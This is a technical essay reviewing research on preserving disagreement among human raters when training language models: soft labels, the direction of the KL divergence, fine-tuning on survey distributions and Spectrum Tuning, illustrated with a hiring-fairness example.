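These replies are convincing for "fair" in the hiring example, but they depend on someone drawing the boundary well. People can present a false claim, or plain prejudice, as just another reading. Sorensen and colleagues suggest listing unreasonable answers to a question and using a program to detect whether a response implies any of them. The list would help enforce a boundary, but someone would still have to decide which answers belong on it.

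Listing several readings can also hide a conflict of interests, even when every reading is legitimate. The media-bias paper reports Sarah Stein Lubrano's similar argument about staged debates between two sides. An applicant who expects to pass the written test and one who expects to fail may disagree about fairness partly because each wants the job. A list of three theories of fairness would hide this motive unless it also showed who gains under each.

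### What raters may answer

Most rating tasks are forced-choice, meaning the rater must pick one answer. A rater who thinks a hiring rule is fair in one sense and unfair in another can't record both judgments. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a single rater may consider more than one rating correct. The paper proposes letting raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply. The marked answers form the rater's response set.

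Forcing raters to choose one verdict loses information, as two hypothetical populations show. In both, some raters accept only one verdict. In the second, 30% of raters accept both and pick either with equal probability when they have to choose.

| | Only "fair" | Only "unfair" | Both | Forced choice (fair / unfair) | Share accepting each (fair / unfair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
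| Population 2 | 45% | 25% | 30% | 60 / 40 | 75 / 55 |

The forced-choice results are identical, but in the second population a majority accepts "unfair" as a reasonable verdict, and no analysis of the forced choices could reveal this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, under their model of how raters choose, forced-choice data determine the response sets only if the task specifies what to do when several answers seem right. The simplest way to do this is to add an option such as "both are reasonable" and tell raters when to use it.

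They tested the practical effect on language models that replace human raters as judges. Developers usually select a judge by how well its forced choices match people's. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen this way performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets, because people and models resolve the same uncertainty differently. Two raters who both think a post could count as toxic or harmless may still make opposite forced choices.

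The researchers did not have response sets from people for these tasks, so they simulated them, varying the chance that a rater who had chosen, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The best forced-choice measure, KL divergence from the human ratings to the judge's, performed nearly as well as response sets until that chance reached about 20 to 30%. How much worse forced choice performs therefore depends on how often people see more than one acceptable answer, which a developer has to measure. A small sample can be enough, since 100 items with both kinds of rating corrected most of the error in the remaining forced-choice data.

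This research is about choosing judges, and it doesn't show that training on response sets makes a model give more readings. It is directly relevant to words like "harmful", because the tasks included judging toxicity under criteria that people can interpret in several ways. Response sets require more thought from raters. They also record only verdicts, so a developer who needs the readings should also let raters mark every acceptable reason.

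### How many raters per item

If a share p of the population holds a reading, the chance that none of n randomly chosen raters holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For reading C, with 10% support, and a panel of ten raters, this is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about a third of such panels would miss C completely. With 100 raters the chance falls to about 0.00003, or one in 38,000. A single supporter may also look like a mistake, so the table includes the chance that a panel contains fewer than two.

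| Raters | No supporter of C | Fewer than two supporters of C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A developer needs 29 raters for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once, or 59 for a reading with 5% support. Estimating C's share takes more raters. Even with 100, the measured share would typically fall anywhere between about 4% and 16%. These figures hold only if the raters are a random sample and the form lets them express C. Otherwise, adding raters may not help.

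Small panels are less of a problem when many items raise the same question. A hundred similar hiring rules with three raters each produce 300 judgments, of which about 30 should reflect C. A model can learn from those 30 if it is trained on all the individual judgments, or on soft labels that record the share of raters who gave each answer. Majority voting removes most of them, because C would win a majority on only 2.8% of three-person panels. On five-person panels the figure falls to 0.9%, so adding raters makes the loss worse.

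A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgments could have ten raters judge each of 1,000 items or 100 raters judge each of 100 items. A sensible compromise is to use large panels on a small set of items, to discover the readings and estimate what share of raters holds each one, then use small panels on the rest and keep every judgment.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement in a real training run. Participants rated 1,761 prompt-answer pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Each pair had an average of 3.1 raters, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the pairs. The researchers then processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

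| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion has good support, but the results are weak evidence about whether the models kept minority readings. The study measured toxicity, and a model can become much less toxic while giving everyone the same interpretation of "fair". Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, so the results depend on its reading of a contested word. The prompts were also all about gender.

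The benefit of keeping every rating may come mostly from finer information about severity, rather than from preserving disagreement. Averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves one number per item and hides who disagreed. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 on the five-point scale average to 2 but become 1 by majority vote, so averaging retains some information about how serious the problem seemed. Keeping one rater's rating per item preserves disagreement across the whole dataset, but it did no better than voting. Consistent with this explanation, a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. The methods also differed in how much data they left. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many ratings as keeping one per item, while requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the items.

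### What three preference datasets let a trainer learn

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of model answers to profiles of their background, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to include some that were controversial or important to their values. Participants rated up to four opening answers on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, so the scores measure how strongly someone preferred an answer. A trainer can use the linked profiles to fit reward models that predict the preferences of different people or groups.

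PRISM is less useful for finding how a population divides over one question, because participants wrote their own prompts and each prompt has only one rater. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses, but overall it skews white, Western and educated, and everyone used English. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which made rating easier but left little room to explain three readings of "fair".

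A more basic limit of PRISM and most other preference data is that raters cannot choose a view that no candidate answer expresses. If all four answers to the employer assume reading A, a supporter of C can only pick the least bad version of A, which the data will record as a preference for A. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how often this could happen. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Answers in English from 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, in 60 to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none expressed "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

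To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets containing an answer that expressed traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing one that expressed survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using another model to choose the preferred answers. Models trained on the varied answers beat their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time, compared with only about half the time for models trained on ordinary answers, even when those came from 21 different models. The models could evidently express these values but seldom did so by default.

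Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a trainer can learn how preferences divide over the same set of answers. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which can help show whether they preferred an answer for its reading of the concept or for its tone. But panels of ten often miss rare readings, and raters had to choose one answer out of four. Asking for "diverse values" also doesn't guarantee that the answers will cover every reading a developer wants to include. A developer who already has a list of readings can ask for an answer based on each one.

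PLURAL generates minority views deliberately instead of waiting for a model to produce them. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, and kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. For each respondent, language models wrote a realistic dilemma, an answer consistent with the person's survey responses, and a plausible answer that conflicted with them. A trainer can use the resulting 500,000 or so examples to teach a model a country's value tendencies. A program could identify a respondent's country from the synthetic answers 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey and 20% by chance, so the synthetic answers preserved most of the differences between countries.

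In PLURAL, each person's position comes from a survey, but a language model writes the reasons for it. If a respondent favours paying a more efficient worker more, the model might appeal to merit, incentives or equal treatment, and the data don't record which the respondent had in mind. PLURAL is therefore better evidence of people's verdicts and priorities than of their readings of a concept.

Training also lost much of what the data contained. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate model for each of five countries, and each model moved closer to its country's profile in an independent study of cultural values. But the models remained much more alike than the countries, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. Fine-tuning only on the preferred answers preserved 30%.

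## Training on the distribution of human answers

A developer who has kept every rater's judgment can use the share of raters who chose each answer as the training target. For the hiring question, the target is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, which is called a soft label. A majority vote would have left only A, which is a hard label. Training on soft labels is the most direct way to achieve distributional pluralism, because the loss is lowest when the model's distribution of answers matches the population's.

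### Why matching the population minimises the loss

With a soft label, the cross-entropy loss averages the negative logarithms of the model's probabilities over all the answers, weighted by the human shares. Write p for the human share of an answer, q for the model's probability of it, and Σ for a sum over the answers. The loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part of the loss is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how spread out they are. The second part is the KL divergence from the population's distribution of answers to the model's. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.

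The divergence cannot fall below zero. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Setting x to q/p gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if q equals p for every answer. The table compares the two kinds of label on the running example.

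| Model's answers (A / B / C) | Loss with soft label | Loss with hard label "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (equal thirds) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0 |

The loss for a perfect match is 0.90, not zero, because people's answers vary and no model can predict which person is answering.

The soft and hard labels also push a narrowed model in opposite directions. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each answer, and the slope of the loss with respect to a score is q − p, the model's probability for that answer minus the label's. For a model at 90/8/2, the soft label gives slopes of +0.30, −0.22 and −0.08, so training lowers the score of A and raises those of B and C. The hard label gives −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02, so training moves the model further towards A.

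### The direction of the KL divergence

This loss uses the divergence from population to model, also called forward KL. The divergence from model to population is called reverse KL. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue for forward KL on the grounds that the two have different minima. Using the same shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they write that reverse KL is lowest when the model always gives the first answer.

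Reverse KL has the same single minimum as forward KL, because the proof above works just as well with p and q exchanged. A model that reproduces the human shares has a reverse KL of zero, while a model that always gives A has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Similarly, the penalty in reinforcement learning uses reverse KL, yet a model whose answers all earn the same reward keeps its 60/30/10 proportions.

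The mistaken claim comes from a valid result. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, which Singh and colleagues cite, fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. When the peaks are far enough apart, minimising reverse KL gives a curve that covers only one of them, while minimising forward KL gives a curve that stretches across both. Neither curve can match the distribution exactly, because a single bell curve has only one peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves an exact version of the result for a model that must choose one component of a mixture. If a model had to give the same reading every time, its reverse KL would be 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C, so minimising it would select A. A language model doesn't have this restriction, because it can divide its probability among all three readings.

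Zucchet and Linderman (2026) state the general rule in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model cannot reproduce the target or starts far from it. Both can happen in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that training one language model to imitate another rarely meets the conditions for the two directions to be equivalent, which include enough capacity and exact optimisation.

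Starting far from the target is a particular concern after ordinary post-training. Suppose a model has narrowed to 99.8/0.1/0.1. Under forward KL, the slope for C's score is 0.001 − 0.1, or about −0.099. Under reverse KL, it is about −0.005, because the formula in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) includes the model's probability of giving C as a factor. Training would eventually recover C with either method, but the initial push is about twenty times weaker with reverse KL.

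Forward KL is therefore still the better choice for restoring rare readings. Its error is also predictable when a model cannot fit the target. Zucchet and Linderman prove that, once training has converged, the model's average entropy on the training data exceeds the target's by exactly the remaining divergence, so its answers are too spread out on average. The result does not cover questions outside the training data.

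### Soft labels in small classifiers

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. They used a fixed, pre-trained model to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small two-layer network on those numbers. They repeated each comparison with ten random starting points.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters per item | KL with hard labels | KL with soft labels | Change |
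|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | −13% |
| POPQUORN | How polite a text is | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | −16% |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous subset | What object an image shows | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | −32% |

The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but in its own results that figure applies only to the images, and the mean across the three datasets is about 20%. Matching raters more closely did not reduce accuracy against the majority label, which rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The soft-label models' uncertainty also corresponded better to disagreement among raters. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of raters' answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

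Politeness comes closest to a contested concept, but even there, a rater who marks a request as impolite does not record whether it was too blunt or not deferential enough. Soft labels preserve different readings of a concept only if those readings are the answer options.

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) found no benefit from soft labels for most of its models. Inoshita and Ueno trained classifiers to assign one of 28 emotions to Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five raters. They measured the distance between the classifiers' predictions and the raters' shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Soft labels did slightly worse than hard ones for three standard methods, with distances of 0.528 to 0.538 against 0.516 to 0.524. For the method the paper proposed, the two kinds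 of label gave almost the same distance. Three to five votes spread over 28 emotions give only a rough estimate of how people in general would answer, which may explain the result, though the study did not test this.

Singh and colleagues go beyond recommending soft labels and argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. This overstates the case, because real labels contain mistakes and small panels add sampling error. The distribution is usually a better target than the majority vote, but developers still need to check where it came from.

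### Sampling one label at a time

Many training programs accept only one correct answer per example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied a way to use the distribution of human answers with such programs. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), their program randomly draws one label for each item in proportion to the raters' votes. The hiring question would be labeled A in about 60% of epochs, B in 30% and C in 10%.

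The program draws each answer with probability p, and the loss for that answer is −ln q, so the expected loss is −Σ p ln q, the same as with a soft label. The only difference is that individual training steps are noisier, most of all for the items that divide raters most.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on all 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H. When they used every rater's vote, sampled labels and soft labels gave almost the same loss against the human shares (0.505 and 0.510), and majority labels did much worse (0.728). When they simulated panels of 5 to 50 raters, sampled labels did better than soft labels at every panel size (0.560 and 0.586 for five raters). None of these advantages was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with only five runs per setting none could have been. The safe conclusion is that sampling is at least as good as soft labels on this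 one image dataset.

The program has to keep drawing new labels. The loss was 0.503 with a new draw every epoch, 0.546 with one every five epochs, and 0.669 with one every fifty. A network that sees the same label for a long time can learn it as the answer for that item. Permanently keeping one randomly chosen rater's label has this weakness, even though the resulting dataset contains the right overall amount of disagreement. Language-model fine-tuning often runs for only a few epochs, so a developer might instead include several copies of each question with different answers.

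### Teaching a language model survey results

Surveys record the share of people who chose each answer to thousands of questions, and a language model can learn these shares with the same loss. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from American surveys with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners or people without a high-school diploma. Each prompt named a group and asked a multiple-choice question. They took the model's probabilities for the option letters as its predicted shares and trained it to minimise the forward KL divergence from the group's real shares.

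The models were tested on OpinionQA, about 500 contentious questions kept out of the training data. The error measure, Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far apart the options are, so predicting "very unlikely" when people said "very likely" counts as a larger error than predicting "somewhat likely". This suits ordered scales, but readings A, B and C of a concept have no natural order, so total variation distance would suit them better.

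| Predictions for OpinionQA | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 chat model, before training | 0.308 |
| Llama 2 chat model, after training | 0.109 |
| Llama 2 base model, before training | 0.173 |
| Llama 2 base model, after training | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 base model with 70 billion parameters, after training | 0.094 |
| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 |

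The chat model had gone through ordinary post-training and put most of its probability on one option, so it began further from people's answers than a uniform guess. After survey training, it matched people's answers almost as well as the base model did. A developer can therefore undo much of the narrowing, at least for multiple-choice questions of this kind. The recovery was less complete on questions from a different survey organisation, where the distance from people's answers was 0.148 for the chat model and 0.121 for the base model.

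The improvement came from the answer proportions in the training target, not just from the extra training. When Suh and colleagues trained the Llama 2 base model only on each group's most common answer, its distance was 0.163, barely better than with no extra training. When they repeated each question 100 times with answers in the human proportions, the distance was 0.107, almost the same as with soft labels, which fits the proof that these two methods have the same expected loss.

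The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data, including every age group. Errors stayed larger for some small religious groups, which an overall average would hide. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times larger would reduce one model's error to about 0.07, still more than twice the human figure. They recommend using such models to pilot surveys, not to replace respondents.

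In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models in a similar way on the World Values Survey, using 46 countries and 150 questions. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, average similarity to people's answers rose from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity was about 0.88 for African countries the model had not seen in training, but only 0.78 for unseen questions, even for countries it had seen.

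They also tested the models after replacing the country in each prompt with another chosen at random. The trained model still scored 0.79, so about four-fifths of its improvement did not depend on which country the question was about. For the base version of the same model, the proportion was about half. Much of what these models learn seems to be how people in general distribute their answers across survey options. A model trained this way might learn that people usually divide over questions of fairness without learning how they divide over a particular hiring rule. The trained models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers did.

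Training can lower a model's average distance from human answers while also narrowing the range of its answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey brought every model closer to people on Wasserstein distance, but reduced the spread of its answers by a further 5 to 14% of the human spread. The most accurate model kept only half of the human spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found better results from training on individual people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical chance that two of a model's answers would match was within 10% of the human figure in all twelve combinations of survey and model, though very small training sets sometimes made the match worse. The studies measured spread differently, which may account for some of the conflict. The second measure also ignores which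 answers are common, so a model that swapped the percentages of a common answer and a rare one could still score perfectly.

### From option letters to ordinary answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between options labelled A to D, so it matters whether survey training changes what a model writes. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) offers some evidence from the small 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Jo first trained the model with soft labels on a larger version of OpinionQA. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.22 across the dataset before training and 0.13 on test questions afterwards.

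Jo compared this with changing the temperature, a setting that spreads out or sharpens a model's probabilities without retraining it. At a temperature of 2, a 90/8/2 split becomes about 69/21/10. The best single temperature brought Jo's model to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers. No temperature can change the order of the answers, so if a model wrongly ranks C above B, only training can correct it.

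Training on one topic nearly always improved the match to human answers on others. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo attributes the pattern to connections between topics. The country-swapping check suggests another possible cause, that training on any survey topic teaches a model how survey answers are usually spread.

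Jo compared the model's free-form replies from before and after training, 100 for each of eight prompts, and saw no discernible difference. Two of the prompts asked for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. This was an informal reading of one small model's output, but it raises the serious concern that a model can learn to divide its probability correctly among option letters and still answer an employer's question about fairness exactly as before. The training also lowered the model's scores on most of the reported topics from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

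Jo then tried open-ended answers, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*. One question was to name something people read besides books. Of 100 respondents, 49 said magazines, 43 said newspapers, and a few named things like road signs. Because an answer can take several tokens, the loss compared the human and model shares for each token, given the tokens before it. Jo gave extra weight to the first token, since it determines which answers remain possible.

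This worked much less well than multiple choice. Total variation distance on test questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, so two-thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match the human distribution. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any human answer fell from about 30% to 20%. The model had only about 870 questions to learn from, a tenth of the dataset, and more data might help. But these answers were only a few words long, whereas an explanation of why a hiring rule is fair can take countless forms, and a developer cannot list them all with the share of people who would give each one.

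The *Family Feud* training also damaged the model's creative writing. When asked for a joke, it consistently gave the set-up and stopped before the punchline. It cut short about one story in three, and more of its stories were about a girl in a village. Its scores on the general-knowledge test improved, though. Jo suggests that the model learned from the training data to end its answers early. The damage probably came from training on very short answers rather than from matching the distribution of human answers, which is one reason to use a wider mix of tasks, as Spectrum Tuning does.

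### One reading for each user

Even if all of this worked, and a model wrote full answers from readings A, B and C in exactly the population's proportions, an employer who asked once would see only one reading. Two employers who asked about the same rule would get different readings 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²). If the rule is fair under A but unfair under B and C, they would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

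The training objective cannot solve this problem, because the loss measures only how often the model gives each answer across many draws. The proportions also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, which some developers might prefer for more predictable answers, 60/30/10 becomes about 78/20/2. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives A, so the other readings never appear even if training preserved them. Reinforcement learning after soft-label training can also narrow the range of answers again.

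Random variety reduces a model's influence on society as a whole, but it doesn't help any individual user see that there is a choice. A model that always gave reading A could make one theory of fairness dominant simply because so many people use it. If a million employers consult the same model, it is probably healthier for 100,000 of them to hear reading C than for nobody to hear it. Someone who asks a friend for advice also usually hears one opinion, and friends differ, but that person usually knows it is an opinion and can ask the friend to defend it.

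Whether one reading per answer is acceptable depends on who sees the distribution. One reading per answer causes no problem in a survey simulation, where the researcher collects thousands of answers or reads the probabilities directly. A content moderation system can also use the probabilities without sampling an answer. If the model predicts that 40% of raters would call a post harmful, the system can send the post to a person for review. Sampling also suits requests such as naming a cat, where the user wants one good option and loses little by not seeing the rest.

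Drawing a reading at random from the distribution is much harder to defend when the answer affects how someone is treated. An applicant could reasonably object if one branch of a company kept a written test and another dropped it because the same model drew different readings of "fair". Always giving the same reading would treat the branches alike, but it would hide the others from both. Here the model should tell the employer that the verdict depends on what "fair" means, or apply a reading that the employer has chosen openly.

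## Training a model to cover open-ended answers and follow a stated reading

Soft labels don't suit full explanations of why a hiring rule is fair, because nobody can list every explanation and the share of people who would give it. A model that could give every reading would still need to apply the one an employer chose. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains both abilities at once and needs only samples of people's answers.

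### What it takes to apply reading B

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass the written test, and the employer tells the model to judge the rule by equal results across groups. The model has to look at the pass rates and ignore that everyone took the same test. It should find the rule unfair, and any change it recommends should bring the pass rates closer together. If it ended by telling the employer that the rule is fair overall because it treats everyone alike, it would be applying reading A instead.

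If 50 men and 49 women had passed, a model following reading B should call the rule fair. A test of faithful steering therefore has to vary the facts as well as the instruction, or a model that always answers "unfair" under reading B could pass. For gaps in between, the model should state the threshold it is using, because reading B doesn't supply one.

Some users show what they want through examples instead of stating it. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "in-context steerability" for a model's ability to let new information in the prompt override its default answer, and they compare this to Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a prompt contains an employer's past verdicts on rules that treat everyone alike but produce unequal results. Assume someone who holds reading A calls such a rule unfair 10% of the time, and someone who holds B or C does so 90% of the time. For each "unfair" verdict, Bayes'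 rule multiplies the probability of each reading by the matching percentage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Model's starting split (A / B / C) | After one "unfair" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 14 / 64 / 21 | 2 / 74 / 25 | 0 / 75 / 25 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 72 / 18 | 1 / 79 / 20 |
| 99.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 86 / 7 / 7 | 41 / 30 / 30 |

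A model that has narrowed severely still favours A after three verdicts against that reading, even though the model reasons perfectly from its starting point. The ratio of B to C never changes within a row, because B and C lead to the same verdict. To separate them, the employer has to give a reason or name the reading.

### How ordinary post-training weakens steering

Sorensen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They compared each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, the chat assistant that the developer made from it. Each prompt described a task and gave examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and the model had to predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer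 a person would prefer, which is close to what chat assistants learn in training.

The same models had no general difficulty with examples. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The problem seems specific to tasks where examples have to change the answer the model would otherwise give.

Instruction tuning harmed the model's probability estimates more than its accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning reduced its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the tuned model gave very little probability to many of the answers people chose.

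These comparisons can't show which part of instruction tuning did the harm, since each company used its own mixture of data and methods. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a controlled test using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained models to favour one end and then told them to answer according to the other.

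With ordinary fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, even on topics left out of training. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effects, which were stronger when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too.

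Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing the instruction or failing to understand it by showing a model both options and asking which one expressed the requested value. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the right option. Refusal accounted for only a small share of failures. Training only on these recognition questions restored much of the lost steering while mostly preserving the default.

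This is useful for a developer who has good reason to make reading A the default. Exercises such as "which of these two answers judges the rule by equal results?" might keep reading B available. But the experiment used deliberately one-sided data, so it doesn't measure how much harder a typical assistant has become to steer.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning fine-tunes a pretrained model on Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks record how individual people answered surveys, judged hate speech or rated chatbot answers, including data from PRISM and Community Alignment. Others consist of interchangeable items such as haiku and baby names, or random draws such as coin flips. About 300 of the 38,800 training sequences come from AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences.

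Each training sequence draws on a single source, such as one person. It begins with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. Each example has an output, such as a survey answer, and often an input, such as the survey question. The model reads the whole sequence, but the loss counts only its predictions of the outputs. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. In those sequences, the loss also excludes the first output, because the model would have no basis for predicting it.

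The program goes through the data only once, so that the model doesn't memorise particular outputs.

A sequence for the hiring question might have the description "One person's explanations of whether hiring rules are fair", followed by that person's explanations for several rules. When the model predicts the first explanation, it has no evidence of which reading the person holds. By the same cross-entropy argument as for soft labels, it gets the lowest loss across many people by giving readings A, B and C in the population's proportions, so training on the first explanation teaches it to cover all three.

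By the second or third explanation, the earlier ones have shown which reading this person uses. The model then gets the lowest loss by continuing with that reading, even if it is rare in the population, so training on later outputs teaches steering. Shuffling the examples lets any of them come first and keeps the model from relying on their order.

As with other fine-tuning, the readings have to appear in the data, and here a developer would need several explanations from each person.

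### What Spectrum Tuning improved

On tasks from sources absent from training, Spectrum Tuning mostly kept the pretrained model's steerability and only sometimes improved it. It matched the pretrained model's accuracy in 10 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell behind in 2. On free text, it did as well in 28 of 33 comparisons. The most relevant of these tasks was predicting opinions that individual British participants wrote in a study of deliberation. On that task, Gemma's loss was 164 for both the pretrained and Spectrum-tuned versions, and 203 for the instruction-tuned version.

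Spectrum-tuned models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives an answer matches how often that answer is right. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's average gap between the two was 0.6 percentage points after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 1.5 for the pretrained version and 22.3 for the instruction-tuned one.

To measure coverage, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check, such as naming a chemical element or inventing an email address. They drew 100 answers per task from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over the three model families.

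| What the prompt contained | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 11.7 | 5.8 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 21.5 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 20.7 | 44.2 | 49.2 |

When given only a description, the instruction-tuned models produced more than 70% valid answers, but they kept repeating themselves. Fewer than 20% of the pretrained models' answers were valid. Spectrum-tuned models produced over 60% valid answers, and about half of those were distinct. No model could have averaged 100 distinct valid answers, because some tasks, such as naming a day of the week, have few possible answers.

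Variants of the training partly support the account of what each output teaches. When the loss counted only the first output, the models did about as well from a description alone (37.9) as with the usual loss, but their score with three examples and no description fell from 42.1 to 33.0. When it counted only the last output, the description-only score fell to 17.1. The variants differed by no more than about 3% in how well they predicted answers from examples, so the evidence is stronger for coverage than for steering.

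These counts treat any two different strings as different answers, so "Kentucky" and "KY" counted separately in the task that allowed either, just as two wordings of reading A would. In another test, with open-ended chat prompts, people judged whether Gemma's answers were valid, and a program grouped answers that were essentially the same. Spectrum Tuning gave significantly more distinct valid answers than the other versions on one set of 100 prompts. On a second set, it did no better than the pretrained model. Many prompts in that set had requirements such as "in five words", which the tuned model often ignored.

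Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the models could match known distributions of answers from a description alone, using seven datasets that were not in the training data. Spectrum Tuning came closer than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for pretrained models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. But it barely changed the pretrained models' results on British participants' political opinions, which are closer to disputes over fairness than film ratings or draws from an urn are. All seven datasets also had a short list of possible answers, so the test doesn't show whether full explanations would follow the population's proportions.

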